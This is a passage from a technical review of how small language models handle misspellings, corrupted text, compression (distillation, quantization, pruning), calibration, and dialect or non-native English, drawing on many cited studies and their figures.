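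Loss is also an imperfect measure of understanding. It fell from 7.21 with 30% of characters altered to 6.73 with 50% altered, although the text had become less readable. The loss appears to include the model's predictions of the altered tokens. Badly damaged text breaks into single characters, which are probably easier to guess than whole words because there are fewer possible characters than words.

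Chan and colleagues compared the internal states of the smallest GPT-2 on clean and damaged text. Altered characters and typing errors changed these states most, and shuffling the tokens changed them relatively little. But these errors can split a word such as "doctor" into two tokens, which moves every later token along by one place. The comparison then matches each later token with the wrong one from the clean text, so some of the measured change comes from this misalignment.

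In their other internal test, the researchers studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads. One head at a time, the researchers replaced the head's output with the one it produced on the clean text and measured how much of the damage this undid. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to helped most. The rank correlation between copying and recovery was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones, and it remained positive after the researchers controlled for each head's layer and strength.

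This does not prove that copying itself repairs the damage. The method also needs every token to stay in place, so it does not work on misspellings that change the number of tokens. GPT-2 is one of the older models that reassemble words slowly, so its layers may be a poor guide to those of current small models.

The results give little reason to think that larger models suffer less damage. With 5% random tokens, the loss was 4.81 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4.29 in the largest, but larger models generally have lower loss on clean text too, so the increase in loss is more informative. When the share of random tokens rose from 5% to 30%, the loss increased by 3.71 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4.00 in the largest, and by 4.65 and 4.69 in the two Qwen models.

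Tao and colleagues similarly found no clear relationship between a model's size and how far altered characters shifted its next-token probabilities. They tested 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When words were missing, the probabilities tended to shift less in larger models. The result for altered characters can be consistent with accuracy tests that favour large models, because probabilities can shift a lot without changing the most likely answer.

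### Surface shortcuts

Small models might depend more on shortcuts because simple rules need fewer parameters than complex ones. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not reliable elsewhere. For example, a model might label a film review positive whenever it contains "excellent". This rule would fail if the review said "excelent" or "far from excellent", but a model that used the rest of the review could still answer correctly.

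If small models rely more on cue words as shortcuts, misspelling a cue word should hurt them much more than it hurts large models, and the gap should be smaller for an error elsewhere in the sentence. Existing experiments do not separate the two cases well. Tsuji and colleagues misspelled the most important words in each definition but did not compare the effect with that of misspelling unimportant ones. In the mathematics tests by Xu and colleagues, the smallest Gemma 3 model lost the largest share of its accuracy. Reliance on shortcuts could explain this, but so could weaker arithmetic or memorised answers.

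Chan and colleagues also ran an attack that picked replacement tokens to raise the loss as much as possible. If small models depended on fragile cues, the attack might be expected to do them more extra harm than random replacement did. With 5% of tokens attacked, the extra loss was 0.57 in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.60 in the largest. This is only weak evidence against the shortcut account, because the attack chose the positions at random and so did not aim at cue words. For now, the claim that small models rely more on shortcuts is mostly conjecture. (Distillation may also pass a teacher's shortcuts on to its student.)

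### Filtered and synthetic training text

Developers often filter web pages for quality before training, and some add text written by larger models. Both practices favour correct, textbook-like prose over forum posts and chat messages, where most misspellings and slang occur. The choice of data can also affect the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from ordinary web pages is more likely to have a single token for the common error "teh" than one built from carefully edited text.

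If missing informal text is the cause, adding it should make a small model more robust without making it larger. Several experiments support this indirectly:

- Tao and colleagues continued training a group of language models on noisy text. With 10% of characters altered, the average shift in next-token probabilities fell from 0.30 to 0.17, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, similar training improved accuracy on sorting news articles by 13% when 30% of the text was corrupted, and clean accuracy did not suffer.
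- Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned models on English text split into tokens in varied ways. The models became more robust to unusual splits in other languages as well.
- Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, also found that varying the splits during training reduced the harm from typing errors. Larger models were less sensitive in their tests, but still not immune.

These experiments show that exposure to altered text helps, but this would explain a size effect only if small models had seen less informal text than large ones, which the experiments do not establish. The three TokSuite models were trained on the same data, with the English text filtered for educational quality, and the largest still handled typing errors best. Differences in data cannot explain that result, though they could well explain why models of the same size from different companies differ so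 much.

Training on more text of the same kind may not help. When Altıntaş and colleagues gave one model 70% more training tokens, its average relative drop went from 22% to 24%. A direct test would compare models of the same size, trained on the same total amount of text, with and without informal text.

### Does a smooth fit need more parameters?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly can take far more parameters than merely fitting it. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the maximum rate at which a model's output changes as its input changes. When this constant is low, a small change in the input cannot cause a large change in the output.

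Suppose a model *f* has *p* parameters and fits *n* training examples, each described by *d* numbers. Let σ² be the noise level, the part of the answers that no model could predict from the inputs, and suppose the model's average squared error on the training data is below σ² by at least ε. With high probability, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

Lip(*f*) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(*nd*/*p*)

With a million examples of 100 numbers each, about a million parameters are enough to fit the data, but √(*nd*/*p*) is then 10. It falls to 2 with 25 million parameters and to 1 with 100 million. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves the minimum steepness.

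The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property. A single smooth function with Lipschitz constant L is then very unlikely to match *n* noisy answers, with a probability of at most about exp(−*nd*/L²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly exp(*p*) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of matching the data, *p* must be at least about *nd*/L², which rearranges to the bound.

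Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker bound, of order √(*n*/*p*), for any data within a bounded region. *Does Order Matter* (2026), in its summary of the field, lists an extension to the loss functions commonly used for classification. Bubeck and Sellke showed that distillation from even a very large teacher can improve the student's bound by only a logarithmic factor.

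Bubeck and Sellke compared their theory with experiments on images of handwritten digits. They estimated that a robust model would need 1 to 10 million parameters, while models in the experiments had needed roughly 0.2 to 3 million. They called this comparison "highly speculative", partly because nobody knows how many dimensions real images effectively have.

Applying the theorem to language models is harder still. A misspelling can be a large step in the input space, because it replaces one token's embedding with those of other tokens that may be far away. Even a smooth model could then respond strongly to "doctro" in place of "doctor". The Lipschitz constant also describes the worst case anywhere in the input space, whereas most tests of typing errors measure the average effect.

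The theorem also applies only to models that fit their training data more closely than the noise level. The next word in a text is often unpredictable, so a language model could fit its training text that closely only by memorising it. Liquid AI's small models were trained on about 28,000 tokens per parameter and could memorise only a tiny part of that text, so the theorem's bound probably does not apply to them.

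A model can memorise a small fine-tuning set, but the bound is too weak to matter for so little data. With 1,000 examples of 100 tokens each, 2,000 numbers per token and 1 billion parameters, √(*nd*/*p*) is about 0.45. This allows a smooth fit, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a fine-tuned model of this size to be brittle.

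## What do distillation, pruning and quantization do to robustness?

Developers make many small models by compressing larger ones. In distillation, they train a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In pruning, they remove some of a trained model's weights (the numbers that multiply its internal signals). In quantization, they keep all the weights but store each one with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16.

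A compressed model is often nearly as accurate as the original on clean inputs, and most evaluations measure little else. But it may lose more accuracy than the original when inputs change, or its confidence may no longer indicate which answers are likely to be wrong.

### Why a student can copy accuracy without robustness

Standard distillation trains the student on a fixed set of examples to minimise this loss:

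L = (1 − λ) · CE(y, p_S) + λ · KL(p_T ‖ p_S)

Here y is the right answer, and p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the possible answers. The cross-entropy, CE, is high when the student gives the right answer a low probability. The KL divergence is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's and grows as they move apart. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the right answer alone. For example, a 70% probability that a film review is positive also indicates that the review is mixed.

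The distillation loss compares the student with its teacher only on the training examples, where the student can often match the teacher by using a simpler rule. Suppose the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In many training pairs, the two sentences share most of their words and one does follow from the other. A student that only counted shared words would agree with an accurate teacher on most of these pairs, but it would wrongly predict that "The judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "The judge was thanked by the lawyer".

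*Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (Kannangara and Dutta, 2026) reports that the gap between teacher and student is substantially larger on shifted data than on data like the training set. The paper doesn't give teacher scores alongside the student scores, so the size of the gap is unknown.

The students' own scores fit the shortcut explanation. After standard distillation from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen2.5 0.5B judged 82% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly but scored 52% on HANS, a test in which the sentences always share their words but the second follows from the first only half the time. A much smaller student from the DeBERTa-v3 family, an older type of model that classifies text, had almost identical results. It is unclear whether the students lost an ability or the teachers never had it without the teachers' HANS scores.

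### Weighting examples by the teacher's consistency

Kannangara and Dutta propose invariance-weighted distillation, which makes the student imitate the teacher less on examples where the teacher's output depends on the wording. It has four steps:

1. **Paraphrase.** The researchers use GPT-4.1-mini to write up to five new versions of each training example, changing features such as formality, sentence structure or shared words. For example, a review that calls a film "absolutely wonderful" might now call it "not disappointing at all". They discard any version that would change the right answer.
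2. **Measure disagreement.** They run the teacher on every version and average the difference between its outputs over all pairs of versions. This average is D. For classification, the difference is a measure that runs from 0 to about 0.69. For answers taken from a passage, it is one minus the word overlap.
3. **Compute a weight.** Each example gets the weight w = exp(−D/τ), where τ controls how sharply disagreement counts. With τ = 1, an example with D = 0 has a weight of 1, and one with D = 0.5 has a weight of 0.61. The researchers then rescale the weights to average 1 in each training batch.
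4. **Train the student.** The student trains on all versions, with the weight applied only to the KL term. Where the teacher wavers, the known right answer therefore has more influence.

Kannangara and Dutta tested both students on two shifted datasets per task. On average, their method beat standard distillation by 4.34 points at judging whether one sentence follows from another and by 14.94 points at finding answers in a passage.

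Most of the improvement came from the paraphrases. Students that trained on the same paraphrases with equal weights already gained 2.6 and 14.5 points. The weighting probably added little because the weights hardly varied. For classification with τ = 1, no weight can fall below 0.5 before rescaling, and the average on the sentence-pair task was 0.87.

The improvement in question answering also came with a large drop in scores on new questions from SQuAD-v2, the dataset that supplied the training examples. The DeBERTa student's score fell from 70.6 to 51.4 and the Qwen student's from 75.5 to 48.8. Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the paraphrases moved the training data away from the original questions.

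Another possibility is that the students stopped declining to answer. About half of the SQuAD-v2 test questions have no answer in the passage, so a model that always answers can score only about 50. If most questions in the shifted tests do have answers, always answering would raise the scores there. One Qwen student trained with a different distillation method seems to have done the opposite. It scored 49.9 on SQuAD-v2 and 2.4 on one of the shifted tests, roughly what a model would get by declining almost everything. The published scores are not enough to tell whether the other students stopped declining. Counting refusals before and after distillation would help show this, and it matters for any product that needs to abstain.

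A low D also does not mean the teacher is right. If the teacher uses a shortcut that survives every paraphrase, it will give the same wrong answer each time, and the example will keep its full weight. Kannangara and Dutta prove that their weighting reduces the influence of surface wording on the student's training, but the proof assumes that wording effects average to zero across the paraphrases, so it does not cover this kind of shortcut.

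### A student can inherit confidence without the accuracy behind it

A student that matched its teacher's probabilities on every input would be exactly as accurate and as well calibrated as the teacher, but real students match them only approximately. Suppose a teacher is 90% confident on average and gets 90% of answers right. A student might learn the same average confidence but get only 75% right, which would give it an expected calibration error of at least 0.15.

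Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, plots confidence against accuracy for a large teacher and a small student, and concludes that distillation does not necessarily transfer calibration. In Huang's alternative, the small model gives a range of probabilities wide enough to contain the large model's with a chosen likelihood. (A later section covers guarantees of this type.)

The problem may be worse for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who has fitted a confidence estimator to the teacher's behaviour and reuses it for the student. The student makes different mistakes, so it gets into situations the teacher rarely reached. The estimator will also be too optimistic wherever the teacher would have recovered but the student cannot.

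Lin and colleagues call the resulting error the calibration-transfer gap. They found that none of the 120 core papers in their review measured it for whole tasks using the student's own attempts. A developer should therefore measure calibration again after distillation, even if the teacher was well calibrated.

### Four bits per weight

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. With 4 bits there are 16 values, and with 2 bits only 4. If a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7, the 4-bit values can be 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. The 2-bit values are 0.5 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.2.

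Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using six main quantization methods and 2 to 8 bits per weight. They asked trivia questions with 15 kinds of perturbation, including typing errors, emojis, slang, doubled words and words translated into another language. Each kind had a lighter version with up to 4 edits per prompt and a heavier one with up to 16.

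Among models with equal total memory (the number of parameters times the bits per weight), 4-bit models were generally the most accurate on both clean and perturbed questions. For example, an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about the same memory as a 4-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, but the larger model's extra parameters help more than the finer rounding helps the smaller one. The larger model is slower, however. In tests with Qwen3, the 8B model at 4 bits took 3.8 milliseconds per token, against 2.5 for the 4B model at 8 bits.

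Quantizing a model below 4 bits changes it too much. Ayadi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of each quantized model and its original. This divergence was small at 4 bits for the 1B, 3B and 8B models. At 3 bits it was noticeably larger, though smaller for larger models, and at 2 bits the models behaved very differently from their originals. Extra training with the rounding in place improved 2-bit models a good deal, but they still did worse than models with more bits.

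Pruning was less successful. Ayadi and colleagues removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights with two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT. Accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores declined as they removed more, though removing half the weights did less harm in larger models. Removing half the weights also saves at most half the memory, whereas quantizing from 16 bits to 4 saves three quarters. Light pruning left models close to their originals but brought no comparable benefit.

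### Do larger models know less about their own errors?

Ayadi and colleagues also report that, when questions were perturbed, larger models' confidence was a worse guide to whether their answers were right. They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one next token and high when it spreads it over many. They calculated AUROC, the chance that a right answer had lower entropy than a wrong one. The table gives their results for the unquantized models, averaged over the 15 perturbations.

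| Model | Clean: accuracy | Clean: AUROC | Light edits: accuracy | Light edits: AUROC | Heavy edits: accuracy | Heavy edits: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 0.683 | 19.2% | 0.636 | 7.8% | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.9% | 0.722 | 38.4% | 0.689 | 18.9% | 0.608 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 0.715 | 51.9% | 0.691 | 28.3% | 0.640 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.8% | 0.503 | 70.6% | 0.557 | 50.3% | 0.595 |

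AUROC under perturbation rises with size from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Only the 70B model has a low AUROC. Perturbation cannot be the cause, because the model's AUROC is at chance level on clean questions and improves as the edits get heavier. The scoring may be the cause, because the researchers averaged entropy over up to 20 tokens, including any text the model added after a short answer. They report similar curves for two other model families, which suggests the pattern may not be limited to one faulty measurement.

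Comparing AUROC between models of different accuracy also raises a more general problem. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that a model with better evidence for its answers also has better evidence for its confidence. Suppose two models choose between two equally likely answers, and both base their confidence on all the evidence they have. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a model that is right 69% of the time will have an AUROC of about 0.66, and one that is right 84% of the time will have about 0.80. The second model's AUROC is higher because it can tell the two options apart more easily, even though it is no better at judging its own answers.

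Servajean and Servajean recommend a measure from psychology that allows for this. The quantity d′ is the distance between the evidence for the two options, in standard deviations. In the example, it is 1 for the weaker model and 2 for the stronger. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the model gave. The ratio meta-d′/d′ is normally 1 if the model uses all its evidence and lower if it uses only part of it. The ratio would be 1 for both models in the example.

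This measure requires two-choice tasks, so it does not directly apply to open trivia questions. Recent work also disputes whether the ratio is fully independent of accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AUROC varies widely among language models and is only imperfectly linked to accuracy.

A rough alternative is to compare entries in the table with similar accuracy. At about 19% accuracy, the 1B model with light edits has an AUROC of 0.636 and the 3B model with heavy edits has 0.608. The larger model no longer has an advantage, though the difference is small compared with the variation between perturbations. At 50% to 55% accuracy, the 3B model has an AUROC of 0.722 on clean questions, the 8B model has 0.691 with light edits, and the 70B model has 0.595 with heavy edits. The 70B model is still clearly the worst, so its low AUROC is not a side effect of its accuracy. These results support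 a warning about the 70B model's entropy scores better than they support a general rule about size.

The accuracy columns favour larger models more. The 8B and 70B models start less than 4 points apart, but light edits lower the 8B model's accuracy by 17 points and the 70B model's by only 2.

### Can rounding make a model more robust?

Ayadi and colleagues conclude that quantization can improve robustness. In their tests of Llama 3 8B, 4-bit versions had accuracy close to the original's under perturbation, and several had a higher AUROC.

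Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, make a similar claim about code-writing models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. They altered programming requests by capitalising letters, swapping in synonyms, or translating them into German and back. In one case, back-translation changed only "given" to "specified", but DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved the wrong problem, while its quantized version still solved the right one.

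Across all such experiments, the quantized model was more robust in 51.59% and the original in 42.86%. If there were 126 comparisons, as these percentages suggest, the quantized model won 65 and the original won 54, a difference that chance alone would often produce.

The measure also compares points lost, which favours models that start with lower scores. Fang and colleagues divided the points lost by the original model by those lost by the quantized one, and counted any ratio above 1 in quantization's favour. A quantized model that fell from 50% to 41% would therefore count as more robust than an original that fell from 60% to 50%, although its relative drop would be slightly larger. The study is good evidence that quantization does little harm to robustness in this task, but weak evidence that it helps.

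The evidence that quantization can improve robustness is stronger in image recognition. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya et al., 2025) tested ten CLIP-type models, which match images to captions and do not generate text. Quantizing them to 8 bits improved robustness to artificial noise, blur and weather effects by 8.9% on average, but slightly reduced robustness to changes of style or content, such as sketches in place of photographs. Both results include only quantized models that had lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary images, so they describe successful quantization rather than the typical attempt.

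Bouguerra and colleagues attribute both results to rounding errors. These errors are about the same size everywhere, so they obscure weak signals, which vary little between images, and leave strong ones mostly intact. Strong signals tend to carry overall shape, and weak ones fine detail. A model that uses less fine detail is less affected by grain or blur, but has more trouble recognising unusual pictures when that requires detail. To check this explanation, the researchers split the models' internal signals by strength and found that, after quantization, the strongest components predicted the image class better than before and the weaker ones worse.

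The same loss of detail seems to increase reliance on shortcuts. On photographs of animals, the relative drop in accuracy from usual to unusual backgrounds grew by 2.6 points with simple 8-bit quantization and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. Rotating the model's internal signals before rounding, which limits the damage from extreme values, avoided the increase at 8 bits and kept it to 4 points with 4-bit weights. It is uncertain how far any of this applies to text, because a typing error such as "doctro" replaces whole tokens and may not resemble the weak signals that rounding removes.

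Quantizing both the image and text parts without further training nearly doubled the calibration error. Adjusting a single number that scales all the model's scores then reduced the error to 1.1% on average, compared with 6.9% for the original models. This shows that the damage can be repaired, but it doesn't show that quantized models are inherently better calibrated, because the original models did not get the same adjustment.

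### Preserving a model's doubt

A quantized model can give the same answer as the original with very different confidence. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 before quantization and 0.95 and 0.05 after it. Accuracy is unchanged, but a system that asks the user whenever confidence is below 80% would no longer ask.

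Close decisions are also the easiest to reverse. The model computes a score for each option and then converts the scores to probabilities. Its choice stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the top two scores. When the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the scores differ by 0.04, so lowering the higher score and raising the lower one by just over 0.02 each reverses the choice. When the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, each score would have to change by about 1.5.

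Many quantization methods run sample text through the model to find out which rounding errors matter most. Developers often use a generic sample, such as Wikipedia articles, which may contain few close decisions. Yang and colleagues instead choose examples on which the original model was in doubt:

doubt = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the original model's two highest probabilities. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a doubt score of 0.98. The main recipe uses 128 sample texts, of which 75% are high-doubt and the rest are generic. The quantization method stays the same, and the model runs no slower afterwards.

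Eight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters were tested at 4 bits. One task was to decide whether a passage contained the answer to a question, which is similar to an assistant's decision about whether to abstain. The quantized models made the same decision as their originals in 74.5% of cases with a Wikipedia sample and 85.0% with the high-doubt sample. The average change in how often a model judged a question answerable was 23 percentage points with the Wikipedia sample and 10 with the high-doubt sample.

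This recipe did worse on six multiple-choice tests where every question had an answer. Agreement with the original was 81.8%, against 83.6% with a sample of random questions from suitable tasks. A different quantization method that needs no sample text reached 86.4%. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should choose the sample based on how they will use the model's confidence.

Compression recipes are designed to preserve the original model's behaviour, including any overconfidence. Even the best recipe changed about one in seven decisions on whether a question could be answered, which is a lot for a product that depends on the model refusing questions it can't answer.

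### Which compression costs robustness

For a fixed amount of memory, the best-supported choice is a larger model at 4 bits, if slower output is acceptable on the device. Quantization to 4 bits seems to reduce accuracy only slightly under typing errors and similar noise, but it can change the model's confidence and refusals enough that these need a separate check. Quantization to 2 bits and heavy pruning reduce robustness, especially in the smallest models.

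This matters for phones, where memory limits push developers below 4 bits. Google's compressed Gemma 4 E2B needs an average of just under 3 bits of memory per parameter, so good results for 4-bit models may not apply to it.

The loss of robustness from distillation is harder to estimate. Student models can do very badly on shifted data, but a fair test would compare each student with its teacher and with a model of the same size trained without a teacher.

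## How do small models handle dialects and non-native writing?

Most robustness tests alter text at random, producing errors such as "doctro" that a writer would correct on a second look. A dialect, however, is a regular system with its own grammar and vocabulary. African American English, for example, distinguishes "She be studying" (she studies habitually) from "She studying" (she is studying now), and using one to mean the other is a mistake in the dialect.

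Anyone can mistype a word, so failures on typing errors affect all users from time to time. Failures on dialect affect the same people every time, although they have written nothing wrong. Non-native writers are also an identifiable group, but their English varies more, depending on their first language and how much they have learned. (Accents cause separate problems in speech recognition, which a later section covers.)

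### One question in two varieties of English

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 test questions on mathematics, logic, programming and planning. One question is about a boy whose school will pay half the cost of a trip:

| Standard English | African American English |
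|---|---|
| "John is raising money for a school trip." | "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip." |
| "He has applied for help from the school" | "He done ask the school fo' help" |
| "How much money is John missing" | "How much money John be missin'" |

The trip costs 300 dollars and John has 50, so he needs another 100 in both versions. The next table gives the share of all questions that some of the models answered correctly.

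| Model | Standard English | African American English | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 45.6% | 41.0% | 4.6 | 10% |
| Phi-3-Small (7B) | 53.0% | 42.1% | 10.9 | 21% |
| Phi-3-Medium (14B) | 51.3% | 45.4% | 5.9 | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.7% | 21.4% | 8.3 | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% | 0.9 | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.8% | 56.2% | 6.6 | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% | 11.6 | 14% |
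| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% | 2.6 | 3% |

Model size does not predict the loss here. Llama 3 8B lost less than the 70B version, and its drop was the only one that could be due to chance. Most of GPT-4o's loss came from planning questions, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o lost 4.3 points overall instead of 11.6.

Some of the losses may come from misread instructions. The speakers rewrote the instructions as well as the questions, and GPT-4o sometimes misread what to name a program. A correct program with the wrong name would probably fail the test.

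### Vietnamese dialects and model size

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the effect of model size because it covers three sizes of Qwen2.5. People from six regions rewrote 400 standard Vietnamese test items in their own dialects. The models had to answer reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and name the emotion in a social media post.

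The table shows average scores over the four tasks. The dialect column is for the central provinces from Quang Binh to Hue, the hardest region for nine of the ten models.

| Model | Standard Vietnamese | Quang Binh to Hue | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 41.0% | 31.8% | 9.2 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.8% | 56.4% | 10.4 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9% | 61.3% | 5.6 | 8% |
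| Gemma 3 4B | 66.6% | 62.1% | 4.5 | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.8% | 43.4% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Vistral 7B | 51.3% | 47.9% | 3.4 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 75.9% | 1.9 | 2% |

Qwen2.5 3B and 7B were equally accurate on standard Vietnamese, but the 3B model lost nearly twice as many points on dialects. Gemma 3 4B matched their accuracy on standard Vietnamese and lost fewer points than either. Vistral 7B, which its developers adapted to Vietnamese, also lost little, but it scored only about 50% on any variety. Tran and colleagues warn against treating a small gap between standard and dialect scores as evidence of reliability.

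Scores fell most on questions about a passage. The question was in dialect and the passage in standard Vietnamese, so the model had to match words across the two. On this task, Qwen2.5 0.5B fell from 38.9 to 17.1, while GPT-4o fell only from 83.2 to 81.6. Northern dialects, which are closest to the written standard, did not lower scores on average.

These figures are approximate because each task had only 100 items, so one answer can move a score by a point. Reviewers judged that 72% of the rewrites fully kept the original meaning and 21% partly kept it, so changes in meaning may account for some of the loss.

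### Dialect text made by rules

Hiring speakers is expensive, so many researchers convert standard tests into dialect automatically. They usually rely on eWAVE, an atlas in which linguists recorded 235 grammatical features across 77 varieties of English.

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used a program based on this atlas to convert BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU into six dialects. For their main comparison, they kept only the questions that each model had answered correctly in standard English. Gemma 2B generally lost the most accuracy. In Singaporean English, the hardest dialect, it got 21.6% of these MMLU questions wrong, compared with 10.1% for Mistral 7B and 11.2% for GPT-4o-mini.

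This way of counting exaggerates a weak model's losses. Every model starts at 100% and can only go down, and lucky guesses often change with the wording. On all the MMLU questions, Gemma 2B scored 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English, so it gained about as many right answers as it lost.

BoolQ is a fairer test because all three models did well on it in standard English. In Singaporean English, Gemma 2B fell from 71.3% to 66.5%, Mistral 7B from 85.4% to 79.8% and GPT-4o-mini from 87.7% to 84.6%. If guessing scores 50%, they lost 23%, 16% and 8% of their margin over guessing. This again suggests that smaller models are more brittle, though three models from three companies are weak evidence.

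### Learner English

In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite six tests in 18 dialects and 20 kinds of learner English. The learner versions imitate beginners and intermediate learners with ten different first languages. They include typical errors found in real learners' essays, such as missing prepositions, and use simpler words in place of difficult ones. All seven models the researchers tested were either proprietary or had at least 70 billion parameters, so the results apply only indirectly to small models.

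The largest drops they report are 12.5% for dialects and 46.3% for learner English. Both come from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell which of two people or things a sentence refers to. These figures appear to be averages over many varieties, and scores fell further on some individual ones, such as Newfoundland English, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 68.3%.

The learner figure probably overstates the models' difficulty. All seven models averaged between 37% and 47% on the learner versions of WinoGrande, below the 50% expected from guessing, so either the models did not answer in the required form or the rewriting changed the right answers.

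Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also suggest that some questions no longer made sense. Six of the seven models scored between 91% and 96% on the original problems but only 75% to 77% on the beginner versions, as one would expect if about a fifth of the problems had become unanswerable. In one example, "twice as many cars as Robert" became "twice many car Robert". Lee and colleagues used a second language model to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, but human judges found that about one in six of the accepted rewrites still did.

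Lee and colleagues conclude that dialect and learner English reduce scores more on reasoning tests than on knowledge tests. In dialect, the models lost an average of 4.7 points on reasoning and 1.3 on knowledge. In learner English, they lost 22.6 and 10.9 points. Most of the difference comes from one reasoning test, WinoGrande. Without it, the average reasoning loss is about 1.3 points in dialect, the same as for knowledge, and about 13 points in learner English.

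The pattern across varieties is more convincing. Accuracy fell more in dialects whose grammar differs more from American English. Models also performed better on the English of French and Italian speakers than on that of Arabic and Turkish speakers. Lee and colleagues think the amount of training text for each variety partly explains the pattern.

### Does rule-made text resemble real dialect?

One objection to automatic dialect conversion is that nobody writes like the result. Lin and colleagues tested this by applying increasing numbers of grammar rules to their standard questions. Accuracy generally fell as they added features, but even the version with the most features reduced it less than text written by speakers did. Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, was the exception and lost more accuracy on the rule-made version. Tests that use automatic conversion may therefore understate the problem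 for most models and overstate it for some small ones.

The speakers also used phrases that no grammar rule would produce, such as "wrap it up" for putting the answer in the required format. This may be why dialect was harder than misspelled text. The researchers added errors to the standard questions until they were as hard for the models to predict as the dialect versions. Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3-Medium still did worse on the dialect.

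*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) presents a conversion system, built with linguists, that changes vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar. Native speakers of six varieties compared its output with text from Trans-EnV and preferred the new system's in about 99% of pairs. The Irish text from Trans-EnV used "thou", which Irish judges called archaic, and kept "linen closet" where an Irish speaker would say "hot press".

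Part of the problem is the atlas. It records grammar but not vocabulary or spelling, and when the linguists rated how common each feature is, their ratings matched the atlas for only 34% of features. The comparison shows that the older text is unnatural but does not prove that the newer text is natural, because the judges chose between two artificial versions. Text written by speakers is still the best test.

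### Recognising a dialect

Oh and colleagues used their conversations to test whether 17 models could identify nine national varieties of English. Accuracy rose with size, from about a third for Qwen3 8B to about 70% for Claude Opus 4.1. On the conversations with the most dialect grammar, every model below 8 billion parameters did worse than a program that always answered "British".

Small models tended to choose American or British English whatever the true variety. They did worse on long conversations than on short ones, probably because a short conversation often fits several varieties, so a default guess is more likely to count as correct. Large models have the same tendency to a lesser degree. Claude Opus 4.1 identified Canadian English only 33% of the time and mistook it for American English almost as often.

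Recognizing a user's dialect can matter in practice. A British user who asks a shopping assistant for red pants wants underwear, while an American wants trousers. Oh and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers in other studies occur because models fail to recognize the dialect, but they did not test this. A model can also answer some questions, such as how much money someone needs, without being able to name the dialect they are written in.

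### Unfamiliar grammar and unknown words

A few grammatical patterns seem to cause much of the trouble. Pan and colleagues singled out three:

- "it" in place of "there", as in "It's a school on this street"
- a missing "is" before a noun, as in "She a doctor"
- "y'all" in place of "you"

The analysis covered questions that contained one of these patterns and that the model had answered correctly in standard English. In Appalachian, Southern and African American English, that single pattern accounted for 64% to 85% of the accuracy lost. Many patterns that lower accuracy occur in more than one dialect, so training on a few of them might help several groups of speakers.

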